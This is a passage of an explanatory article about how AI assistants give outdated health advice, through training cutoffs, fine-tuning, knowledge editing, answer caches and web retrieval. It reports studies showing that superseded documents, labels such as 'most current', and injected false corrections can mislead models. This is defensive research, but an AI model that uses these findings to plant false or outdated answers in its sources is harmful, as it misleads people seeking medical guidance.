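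Claude Sonnet 4's earlier drop, in February 2023, took its average from 1.25 to 0.93. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later text. That may be right, but in their results at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either February 19 or February 26, 2023, and nine companies seem unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or something changed in the web text that all the companies use.

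Question wording can have this kind of effect. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that questions written by a language model could produce a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. The last drop for each model is more reliable than the earlier ones, particularly where refusals jump at the same time and the developer gives a similar date.

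Pęzik and colleagues also describe a medical case, although none of the 1,713 questions was chosen to test health guidance. They indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective US workplace standards. It omitted the European Union's limit of 15 micrograms, set in February 2024, and did not indicate that its information might be old.

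The tests indicated that the model's cutoff was around October 2023, so the new limit was missing from its weights. For a worker in Germany, the answer was also wrong because it used another country's rules, a mistake a newer model could also make. Unlike a question about the news, this one gave no clue that it needed recent information, and neither would "How long should I isolate?"

### Medical answers that changed

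To test models' medical knowledge directly, Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of all Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They had a language model turn each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced 16,501 questions. A physician and a biomedical engineer checked 100 of them and judged 95 percent of the questions and 92 percent of the verdicts correct.

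Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on a third of them (512). Those 512 form the second question set, and the two annotators checked every verdict in it by hand. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may help, though the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against the risk of resistant bacteria. The most common change was like this one, from "not enough information" to a firmer verdict. Many of the changes in the set are therefore milder than the CDC's reversal on masks.

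The researchers gave eight models each question with no documents to consult. Their scores are F1 values, which combine how often a model is right when it gives a verdict with how many of the cases for that verdict it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for the changed questions use the same answers twice, marked once against the latest verdict and once against the outdated one:

| Model | All questions | Changed, latest verdict | Changed, outdated verdict | Answers giving the outdated verdict |
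|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 37.1% |

All eight models did worse on the changed questions, averaging 32.3 against 40.7 on the full set. Six matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones. The last two models in the table also did worse on the changed questions, despite extra training on biomedical papers.

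These numbers are weaker evidence of memorised old advice than they appear. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 and give the outdated verdict a third of the time. The models gave it in 32 to 41 percent of their answers, so several were barely different from guessing. The scores are clear evidence that the models had not learned the new verdicts, but only faint evidence that they preferred the old ones. Vladika and colleagues have other evidence for that preference. They read a large number of the models' explanations for their answers and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Some answers cited Cochrane reviews that were a decade old.

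The pattern over time is consistent with newer findings having less influence on a model's weights. Across five of the models, the average score on the full set was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. All the models had cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoffs can't explain poor results on reviews from 2018 or 2020. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline for newer clinical guidelines. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations across 4,290 scenarios that simulated changing guidelines.

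### One guideline, two dates

A 2025 study, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, tries to isolate the effect of the cutoff. It compares two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline, version 5.0.0 (August 25, 2021) and version 11.0.0 (June 26, 2023). The researchers automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions from the recommendations that differed. They gave the same questions and instructions to models from OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama series, using settings that remove random variation from the answers.

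GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose presumed cutoffs fall before June 2023, did significantly worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored over 90 percent. The researchers conclude that a model's accuracy depends on the period its training data cover as well as on its size. A later version of the study, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), repeats these results and warns that users may trust a fluent answer too much when its content is old.

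The design doesn't separate the effect of the cutoff from other differences between model generations. GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo in almost every respect, and would probably have beaten it even on a guideline that had never changed. All 363 questions concern recommendations that did change, so the results can't rule this out. Adding questions about unchanged recommendations would make the comparison cleaner. If the older models did well on those and badly on the rest, the cutoff would be the likely reason. GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached similar scores, which does support the cutoff explanation, because greater general ability brought little further gain once a model had the newer guideline.

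GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were also tested in *Facts Fade Fast*, where they did about as well as guessing on changed verdicts. The scoring differs, and a multiple-choice question shows the model the new answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The subjects also differ. Thousands of people wrote about COVID-19 treatments, and some of the changes between versions 5 and 11 must have appeared in intermediate versions, so people had months or years to write about them online. Few people outside the specialty write about an updated review of antibiotics for children's urinary infections.

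If that explanation is correct, a model should learn the main change in emergency guidance fairly well, provided that its training data extend some months past the change. Its knowledge of the exceptions would lag behind. Newspapers widely reported in December 2021 that the CDC had cut isolation to five days, but the longer period for people with severely weakened immune systems got far less attention, so a model would have had fewer chances to learn it.

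### The stated cutoffs of late 2026

Developers do not all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call the stated date more of a guideline than a guarantee. It may cover only the main phase of training, while user data the developer collects later may add slightly newer information. Some developers give no date. Anthropic lists two dates for each model, one for the end of the training data and one for "reliable" knowledge. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are the same month.

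The gaps between stated cutoff and release for four leading models are as follows:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6 months |

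Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview* give the cutoffs for the two Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers its release, which began with a limited set of organisations. The cutoff for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and is less certain than the others. Rojas (2026) reported that model's release in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

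These gaps are shorter than some earlier ones. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 had a stated cutoff ten months earlier. But a newer model does not always have newer knowledge. An operator who replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November got a model released 75 days later, but its training data ended only 18 days later. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have the same stated cutoff month. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also shared a cutoff month, January 2026.

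The gap also grows after release. Developers rarely make major updates to a released model's weights, partly because further training can damage what the model has already learned. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, so operators may still be using it 14 months after its training data end. Unless they supply newer documents, its answers will then rely on health guidance at least that old.

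If GPT-6.2 Astra's dates were moved back to 2020, during COVID-19, the model would have had a cutoff of May 18 and a release six months later, on November 17. It would have missed WHO's new advice on masks, the end of the authorisation for hydroxychloroquine, both changes to the CDC's testing advice, and the aerosol text that the CDC posted and took down. By the release, its old answer on testing would have happened to be right again. The CDC's advice to wear cloth face coverings would have appeared in only the last 45 days of the training data, so the model might well have still told healthy people that they did not need a mask.

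## Fine-tuned models and saved answers that are not refreshed

A hospital that built its own assistant on a model like that one would have inherited the old mask advice, and could easily have reinforced it through fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model, an organisation collects example questions with the answers it wants, often based on its own leaflets, and trains the model to make those answers more likely. Some organisations adjust all of the model's weights. Others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of weights that are added to them.

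An organisation's fine-tuned copy of a model stays as it is until someone trains it again, even if the original developer releases a newer model. If the organisation used LoRA, it can't simply attach its LoRA weights to the newer model, because training fitted them to the old one.

A fine-tuned assistant can therefore be out of date because of its base model or its fine-tuning data, and updating one may not fix the other. If the hospital moved to a newer base model but fine-tuned it on the same leaflets from March 2020, the new model would learn the old mask advice. If the hospital revised the leaflets but kept the old base model, the assistant would still rely on old knowledge for questions the leaflets didn't cover.

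### WHO's health avatar

The World Health Organization had trouble with an old base model in SARAH, a chatbot it introduced on April 2, 2024. Nix (2024) reported in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* that SARAH relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5, whose data ended in September 2021. When reporters asked whether the FDA had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, SARAH answered that it was still in clinical trials. The FDA had approved the drug in January 2023, 15 months before SARAH's launch.

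According to Quartz, WHO claimed to have trained SARAH with the latest information from the agency and its partners. Even if it had, new material on smoking or stress would not correct an old answer about a drug. SARAH should also have declined the question, because WHO had programmed it not to discuss specific drugs.

The case is limited evidence about fine-tuning because neither available account makes clear whether WHO changed the model's weights or supplied documents along with each question. Nix writes that SARAH "was trained on" ChatGPT 3.5, and WHO's *S.A.R.A.H* page describes a prototype built from the agency's own validated materials. SARAH could apparently look some things up, since it gave details from a recent WHO hepatitis report, but only after a second prompt to check the agency's website. The lecanemab answer illustrates that an assistant can launch under a health agency's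 name with knowledge that is two and a half years old. WHO no longer has SARAH in active public use.

### Four ways to change the weights

Anyone who wants to correct a model's own knowledge has four main options. The times below are rough estimates for the computing alone, and testing the result may take longer.

| Method | Rough time | What it can fix | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Months | Anything the new training data cover well | Answers on any subject may change, and operators have to remake their fine-tuned copies |
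| Continued training | Days to weeks | A large body of new material | Older knowledge that the new material doesn't repeat |
| New fine-tune | Hours to days | Advice in the operator's own examples | Some answers on unrelated subjects |
| Knowledge editing | Seconds to minutes per fact | The answer to one question | Some unrelated answers, and more as edits accumulate |

Full retraining is too slow for an emergency, and it may not remove the old advice, because old text usually outnumbers new text. One alternative is continued training, in which the developer trains the existing model further on recent text. To keep the model from losing what it learned earlier, developers usually mix in some of the earlier training text, a method called replay. After guidance is reversed, some of that earlier text contains the advice the developer is trying to replace, so someone would have to find and remove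 that advice first.

Fine-tuning again is more practical for a hospital that has its model's weights and a manageable number of leaflets. An operator that pays to use a closed model can fine-tune it only through the developer's service, if at all, and has to leave the other methods to the developer.

Knowledge editing is the most tempting option when only one number has changed. Methods such as ROME treat part of the model as a lookup table in the form of a matrix, W. An internal vector k represents the subject, say the isolation period, and multiplying it by W gives a vector that leads the model towards "ten". The method looks for a small change Δ such that

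(W + Δ)k = v

where v is a vector that leads towards "five". A newer method, AlphaEdit, also requires Δk′ to be zero for vectors k′ that represent knowledge the editor wants to keep. In practice it can only use a sample of such vectors, so some damage elsewhere is still possible.

### Whether an edited fact carries over

*Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedEditBench, which tests whether a model can use an edited medical fact or only repeat it. The researchers took exam questions that came with explanations and kept only those the model got wrong on its own but right when given the explanation, so that there was an error to correct and the explanation supported the answer.

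After an edit, the model answers three kinds of question. The first is the original exam question with its answer options reordered. The second applies the same fact to a new clinical scenario written by a stronger model. The third covers other topics, to check whether the edit made those answers worse. The questions were chosen so that the model scored 0, 0 and 100 percent on the three kinds before editing.

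Chen and colleagues tried six methods on three small open models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, after single edits that supplied only the correct answer:

| Method | Edited question | New scenario | Other questions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
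| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

No method got half of the edited questions right, although earlier tests on general facts had reported success rates above 90 percent. If the new scenarios have four options, as the exam questions do, a model that an edit had merely confused would score about 25 percent on them by guessing. By that standard, MEMIT and AnyEdit carried almost nothing over from the edits to the new scenarios. LoRA, which is ordinary fine-tuning on a very small scale, carried over the most, but it also made 29 percent of the previously correct answers wrong.

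The results improved when the researchers had the model write out a chain of reasoning from the reference text, then edited the model with that reasoning instead of the bare answer. With LoRA, the score on new scenarios rose from 41.6 to 50.3 percent, with no further loss on the other questions. An operator could do the same with a new guideline and its published rationale, but the model would still fail on about half of new scenarios.

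Repeated edits did much more damage. LoRA's accuracy fell almost to zero after 50 to 100 edits in a row. This is a good reason to start each new fine-tune from the clean base model rather than the last copy. After 50 edits with MEMIT, both Llama models scored zero on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, and produced text such as random punctuation. AlphaEdit did far less damage. After 100 edits, Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic score had dropped only from 77.9 to 76.5 percent, though the model lost 9.5 points on a separate set of medical questions.

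More encouragingly, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning carefully chosen parts of three models added medical facts from a set of 930 edits without harming the models' general abilities. The set had no reworded questions, however, so the result doesn't show whether the models could apply the facts.

MedEditBench tests only models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. It edits facts the models had got wrong, rather than once-official advice repeated on thousands of pages. Such well-known advice could be harder to replace, since earlier work that Chen and colleagues review found popular facts the hardest to edit. Chen and colleagues also leave for future work whether an edit spreads through several connected facts.

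### A worked case: returning to work

When emergency advice changes, an edit to one answer often needs to carry over to related questions. Suppose a hospital edits its model after the CDC's change of December 27, 2021, so that it answers "How long should I isolate?" with "five days" instead of "ten days". The edit should also change the model's answer when a recovering bus driver whose symptoms began on Saturday, January 1, asks when they can go back to work.

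If January 2 counts as day one, isolation ends on January 6. The driver can return to work on Friday, January 7, and should wear a mask around others through January 11. Under the old advice, they would have stayed home until Wednesday, January 12. To get this right, the model has to connect returning to work with the end of isolation, use the new isolation period, check that the driver is improving, and add the five days of masking.

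The model may not go through those steps. Its training data probably included employers' policies and news articles that said directly that staff could return after ten days, and an edit to the isolation period may not change what the model learned from them. The model might also mix the new period with the old return date. In one example, Chen and colleagues used MEMIT to change an answer from "amalgam" to "gold". The edited model kept much of its old reasoning in favour of amalgam and contradicted itself. A driver could similarly get an answer that gives isolation as five days but the return date as January 12.

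The edit could also make the model answer "five days" when it shouldn't. That would be dangerous advice for a patient with a severely weakened immune system, who may need to isolate for much longer. Someone whose symptoms are getting worse on day five shouldn't go back to work either. The CDC's advice included conditions like these, but the edit changed only the number. The hospital would need to test the edited model on all of these questions before releasing it, which would take away much of the speed that made editing attractive.

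### Saved answers and time to live

Updating the model doesn't help a user who gets a saved answer from the operator's cache. An exact-match cache reuses an answer only if the new question has the same text as an old one. *MemBoost* (2026) describes semantic caching, which also reuses answers for questions that are close in meaning.

To compare meanings, a program turns each question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. For two embeddings a and b it calculates

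similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a threshold, the user gets the saved answer. AWS's *Best practices*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, suggests a strict threshold of 0.95 for medical uses, at which it expects the cache to answer about 25 percent of questions. At 0.75 the figure is about 90 percent, with more risk of a wrong match. In an example from Redis' *Cache LLM Responses*, a guide to a widely used database, a loose setting matches "What is the capital of the country where Nice is located?" to a saved question about the capital of France. The answer, Paris, happens to be right. A loose match between "Do I need a mask?" and "Do I need a mask if I'm vaccinated?" could easily produce a wrong one.

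Microsoft warns in its documentation that its semantic cache can return responses that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe". A stricter similarity threshold helps only with mismatched questions, not with outdated answers, because a question about masks asked on Saturday perfectly matches the same question asked on Thursday, even if the guidance has changed.

The usual protection against old answers is a time to live, after which the cache discards an entry. AWS recommends 24 hours for "documentation, policies", which it says change infrequently. If the cache saves an answer at 5:59 p.m. on Friday and an agency reverses its advice at 6:00, people will keep getting the old answer until 5:59 p.m. on Saturday. If people ask the question so often that the cache replaces the entry as soon as it expires, the old answer will last 12 hours on average after a change and 24 at most. If they ask it 10,000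 times a day, they will get about 5,000 old answers on average and up to 10,000.

When a cached answer expires after 24 hours, the assistant composes a new one. If its index still holds the old page, the cache will save the old advice for another day. A 24-hour cache and an index that is 24 hours behind can therefore keep old advice in use for up to 48 hours.

Some settings let saved answers stay in use indefinitely. In Redis' semantic cache, entries never expire unless the operator sets a time to live, and that time restarts whenever a question matches the entry. A 24-hour limit therefore removes an answer only after 24 hours without a matching question, so the answer most people ask for during an emergency might never expire.

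### Clearing answers after a change

An operator who knows that the guidance has changed can delete outdated entries before they expire, but finding the right ones is difficult. AWS provides a short program that deletes every entry whose saved question contains a given keyword. A search for "mask" would miss "Do I have to cover my face at the supermarket?", which may share a saved answer with dozens of other wordings. It would also miss "How do I stay safe on the bus?", because only the answer mentions masks. And it would delete the answer about N95 respirators, which was still correct after the CDC's reversal.

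Searching by meaning would find the question about covering one's face, but it is hard to choose how similar a question must be to count as a match. "When can I go back to work?" is not very close in meaning to "How long is isolation?", yet its answer depends on the same number. A threshold loose enough to find it would probably also find questions about sick pay.

Deleting all the saved answers is safer and may not cost much. In AWS's example figures, a one-gigabyte cache holds about 170,000 answers and a call to the model costs 1.5 cents, so replacing every answer would cost about $2,550. The bigger risk is that all the questions would go to the model at once, when people are rushing to ask about the change. An operator should check beforehand that the system can handle this.

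A more precise solution is to record what each answer depended on. *FinCacheServe* (2026) describes a cache for answers about financial documents that ties each answer to the document versions and evidence behind it and the model that wrote it. If a health assistant did the same, a new version of the CDC's isolation page would invalidate every saved answer based on the old one, however the user had worded the question. This would not catch answers that the model wrote from its weights without consulting a document.

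*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes FreshCache, a system that tries to predict when a saved answer has gone out of date. It sorts questions into classes by how fast the relevant web pages usually change. In a test 24 hours after the pages were first saved, a cache that kept answers for a fixed time in each class drew 14.9 percent of its reused answers from pages that had since changed. A simpler version of FreshCache cut this to 3.3 percent, and a version with a trained predictor cut it to 0.1 percent. A language model judged that only 34.3 percent of the page changes would have made the saved answer wrong. On two outside sets of questions, the trained version reused far fewer answers, so its savings may not carry over to other subjects.

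Past change rates are a poor guide to a sudden reversal, however. For slowly changing subjects, which include policy, the simpler version estimates the chance that an answer is out of date after t days as

1 − 2^(−1.5t/16)

and reuses the answer as long as this is no more than 10 percent. After one day the estimate is 6 percent, and it takes about 39 hours to reach the limit. The CDC's announcement would have made the real figure for its old mask advice 100 percent at once. A prediction like this is useful for pages that nobody is watching, but news of an actual change should override it.

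### Documents prepared in advance

Operators can also save a model's intermediate computations instead of its finished answers. When a model processes a document, it computes sets of numbers for each token and uses them as it writes. An operator who supplies the same leaflets with every question can store these numbers to avoid recomputing them. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested two versions on Llama 3.1 8B: the numbers exactly as the model computed them, and a "cartridge", a smaller version that takes extra training to produce.

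Nobody can correct a single line in either form. The numbers for token 1,001 depend on the thousand tokens before it, so changing "ten" to "five" near the top of a leaflet alters nearly everything stored after it. With the exact saved state, the remedy is simple, because the model only has to read the corrected leaflet once more. Cartridges cost much more to replace. Shepard built one from a patient's record and then added a new patient's record 13 times, comparing several ways of rebuilding it. The table gives the cost of the last rebuild, in hours of work for one graphics processor (GPU), and the accuracy afterwards:

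| Method | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0 | 35.0% |
| Train on the new record only | 0.34 | 37.5% |
| New record plus half of the earlier training data | 2.62 | 51.8% |
| New record plus all of the earlier training data | 5.35 | 52.5% |
| Start again from scratch | 5.03 | 46.4% |

The cheapest update was hardly better than no update. Replaying half of the old data worked about as well as replaying all of it, and cost half as much as starting again. The test could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so the order of the last three rows may be due to chance. Shepard was also adding records rather than replacing facts. After guidance is reversed, replaying the old data would probably bring back the old advice unless someone had removed that advice from the data.

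Shepard then tested whether an operator could skip the rebuild and serve a correction alongside the old memory. Each text was about 6,000 tokens long and contained one outdated fact, which a separate sentence corrected. Most of the questions required the model to combine two facts, as the bus driver's does. With one correction beside the old text, the model answered about 34 percent of these correctly, and the score was almost the same whether the correction was ordinary text or part of the saved state. When the correction was one of 512 updates, most of them about other facts, the score fell to 9 percent. It rose to 23.5 percent when the system first searched for the most relevant updates. On questions that needed only one fact, the best method scored about 80 percent.

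The model scored 100 percent with the full corrected text in the prompt because Shepard had kept only the questions it could answer that way. Before this selection, it had answered 228 of 328 questions (70 percent) correctly from the corrected text. The comparison still strongly favours replacing the old leaflet over attaching a correction to it.

How the correction was worded mattered more than how it reached the model. A sentence that included the user's question along with the new answer worked 93 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a labelled new value without the question. On another small model, Qwen3-8B, an ordinary correction worked 58 percent of the time and one that named the question 94 percent, so the size of the problem varies between models. For the bus driver, "Isolation is now five days" would be a weaker correction than one beginning "When can someone with COVID-19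 go back to work?" The operator would have to write a correction of this second kind for every question the change affects. The operator would also have to control who can add them, because when Shepard attached a false answer to the question in the same way, Llama adopted it 88 percent of the time.

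## Search and retrieval that return superseded documents

An assistant that searches the web can find newer advice than its weights contain. But the pages it searches belong to thousands of organisations, and nobody can replace them all when guidance changes. The assistant can therefore retrieve superseded advice, which can mislead even a model that would have answered correctly without any documents.

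### From a stored page to an answer

Suppose someone asked a search-based assistant "Do healthy people need to wear a mask?" on Saturday, April 4, 2020, the day after the CDC changed its advice. A program called a web crawler has already copied web pages into a search index, usually cut into short passages. The search scores these passages on how well they match the question and passes the top few to the model.

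A crawler that had not visited the CDC's site since Thursday would have missed the new advice. A crawler that did return would still have had to find a new address, because the CDC published the recommendation as a separate document. Crawlers normally find new addresses by following links from known pages.

Once a new document is indexed, it still has to rank above the old ones. Many search engines treat links from other sites as a sign that a page is important, so a page published last night, with hardly any links, can rank below one that has been collecting them for months. The new document's wording may also lower its rank. The CDC wrote about "cloth face coverings" while most people asked about masks, so an old page headed "Do healthy people need a mask?" would match the question more closely.

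Searching by meaning can find documents worded differently from the question, but it doesn't account for their dates. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, so comparing meanings alone doesn't show which one is in force. The same problem would arise with the CDC's ten-day and five-day isolation advice.

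Even an up-to-date copy of the CDC's site would have competed in search results with hospital, school and newspaper pages that repeated the March advice. If the system passes five passages to the model, four of them might come from those pages, even if nobody has planted a false document.

### How often a stored copy is current

An operator can estimate how much of the problem comes from slow revisits. Let r be the page's change rate and I the time between the crawler's visits. If changes arrive at random, the chance that the page is still the same at a time t after a visit is e^(−rt). Averaging this from one visit to the next gives

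share of time the stored copy is current = (1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

Cho and Garcia-Molina used this formula in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (2000) to study how search engines should keep their copies up to date. WHO updated its mask guidance 21 times in 45 months, so r is about 0.47 a month. If a search engine visits the page monthly, rI is also 0.47, and its copy is current (1 − 0.625) / 0.47 = 80 percent of the time.

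The table compares this with a much faster pace of one change every three days. The CDC's advice on how the virus spreads changed about that fast in September 2020, when the agency posted text on aerosols on a Friday and removed it the following Monday.

| Time between visits | Current at WHO's average pace | Current with a change every three days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 80% | 10% |
| One week | 95% | 39% |
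| One day | 99% | 85% |
| One hour | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With weekly visits, the copy would be out of date more than half the time in a busy period, though that schedule looks adequate in the middle column.

The formula is reliable only to the extent that changes arrive at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina copied about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999 and found that the gaps between changes fitted the random pattern well. Li, Cline and Loguinov, in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (2015), object that this test pooled many pages, which can make clustered changes look random. They instead examined a single page, Wikipedia's most frequently edited article, on George W. Bush, and found that its 44,296 edits in ten years came in bursts with long gaps between them. Eight visits a day, far fewer than the formula calls for, would have kept a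 copy current 80 percent of the time.

Clustering can therefore make the formula underestimate how much of the year a copy is current, because the copy stays current through the quiet months however rarely the crawler visits. The hours when it is out of date fall mostly in the bursts, when people are also likely to be asking. An operator whose copy of a guidance page was current for 95 percent of last year can infer little from that about how current it is in the week of a reversal.

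A crawler also has to divide its visits among many pages. If it does so to keep as many copies current as possible, it might neglect a page of emergency guidance because officials keep revising it. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated the best way, by this measure, to divide five daily visits among five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day. The first four pages should get 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 visits, and the last should get none, because its copy would go out of date again so soon that the visit does more good on another page.

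Li and colleagues analyse a different goal, minimising the number of updates a user misses, with each page weighted by how often people request it. The best visiting rate for a page is proportional to the square root of the product of its number of requests and its change rate, so no page that people request drops to zero visits. If an emergency made a page 100 times as popular and it changed four times as often, it should get 20 times as many visits relative to other pages.

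Crawling a page more often only keeps the stored copy matched to the live page. If a school posted the CDC's old mask advice on its website in March 2020 and never edited it, the crawler's copy would have counted as current ever since because it matched the page, although the advice ended on April 3.

### One outdated passage among current ones

An index will contain some superseded text, so how a model responds when it receives both versions matters. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this from changes to Wikipedia. They compared monthly copies of nearly all its articles from June to November 2024, starting with whole sentences and then looking in finer detail. They trained a small model on 2,000 pairs of sentences checked by human annotators and used it to discard edits that changed only the style. A larger model turned each remaining change into a question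 with a current answer and an outdated one. The test has 96,124 questions and a search engine that covers 219,463 documents, including old versions of the articles.

Ouyang and colleagues gave three open models a sample of 10,000 questions, along with the passages the search returned. In each prompt, they included the current date and each document's last-modified date, and told the model to prefer the most current information. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong or misleading answer scored −1. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 51.7 percent of the maximum score.

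Retrieving only outdated passages did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant. The models tended to repeat outdated passages confidently, but often answered "I don't know" when the search found nothing relevant. For a health question, that answer is unhelpful but leaves the person free to look elsewhere.

Outdated text also made answers worse when the model was given the current answer alongside it. In the comparison below, the model always receives one passage containing the current answer and two others. Those two are either both irrelevant, though similar in subject, or one irrelevant and one outdated.

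| Model | Score, two irrelevant passages | Score, one irrelevant and one outdated | Wrong answers, two irrelevant | Wrong answers, one irrelevant and one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one roughly tripled the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and nearly quintupled those from Qwen2.5 7B. Extra irrelevant passages had little effect. Llama 3.1 70B lost less than one point when given six of them instead of two.

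The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed between models. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9 when the current one came first and 61.0 when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.8 with the current one first and 61.5 with it last. An operator who found the best order for one model could get much worse results by keeping that order after switching to another.

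Ranking newer documents higher helped only partly, because it pushed some current answers out of the top results along with some outdated documents. Without any weight for dates, the top five results included an outdated document for 88 percent of questions and a document with the current answer for 87 percent. Favouring recent documents lowered the first figure to 50 percent and the second to 70 percent.

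*HoH* may exaggerate this difficulty because its outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles and closely resemble the current ones, while old pages on the open web vary more. But successive versions of official guidance are often nearly identical too, with one number or condition changed. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict better.

### When the model already knew the right answer

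*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested official advice instead of encyclopedia facts and included a much newer model. To isolate the damage from retrieval, it counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a document.

They collected 317 changes from dated official sources, 87 of them in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Guidelines once recommended beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, for example, even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and later withdrew or narrowed that advice. Ahmed and colleagues call all 317 changes reversals, though some only narrowed the old advice. For each one they wrote a question, the current and superseded answers, and a short document supporting each answer. Their first measure is

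poisoning rate = correct answers lost after reading the outdated document / correct answers given without it

An outdated document introduced neutrally, as retrieved documentation from a given year, made Llama 3.1 8B lose 30 percent of its correct answers on the medical questions (16 of 53) and Qwen2.5 7B lose 37 percent (19 of 51). Adding the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised the losses to 66 and 75 percent. In each model, the instruction turned 19 more correct answers wrong and restored none of those already lost.

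An operator could reasonably give that instruction to stop a model from using the old advice in its weights instead of a new page, and it works well for that purpose. The models followed whichever document they got. When the researchers supplied the current medical document instead, six open models gave the right answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, and none lost a correct answer.

Labels can have a similar effect. Even without the instruction, describing the outdated document as the "most current" one raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 37 to 61 percent, though Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 30 to 34 percent. Labeling every retrieved passage "latest guidance" is therefore risky and has no obvious benefit.

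The next table gives the poisoning rates in all four fields. For the four open models, the prompt used both the label and the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

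With no document, GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) answered at least 92 percent of the questions in every field correctly. After reading one outdated document, it no longer answered correctly 74 of the 83 medical questions it had gotten right. Its rates for software and platform policy are rough because they are based on only 18 and 15 questions, respectively. All five models did worst in medicine, and larger models were not reliably more resistant to outdated documents than small ones.

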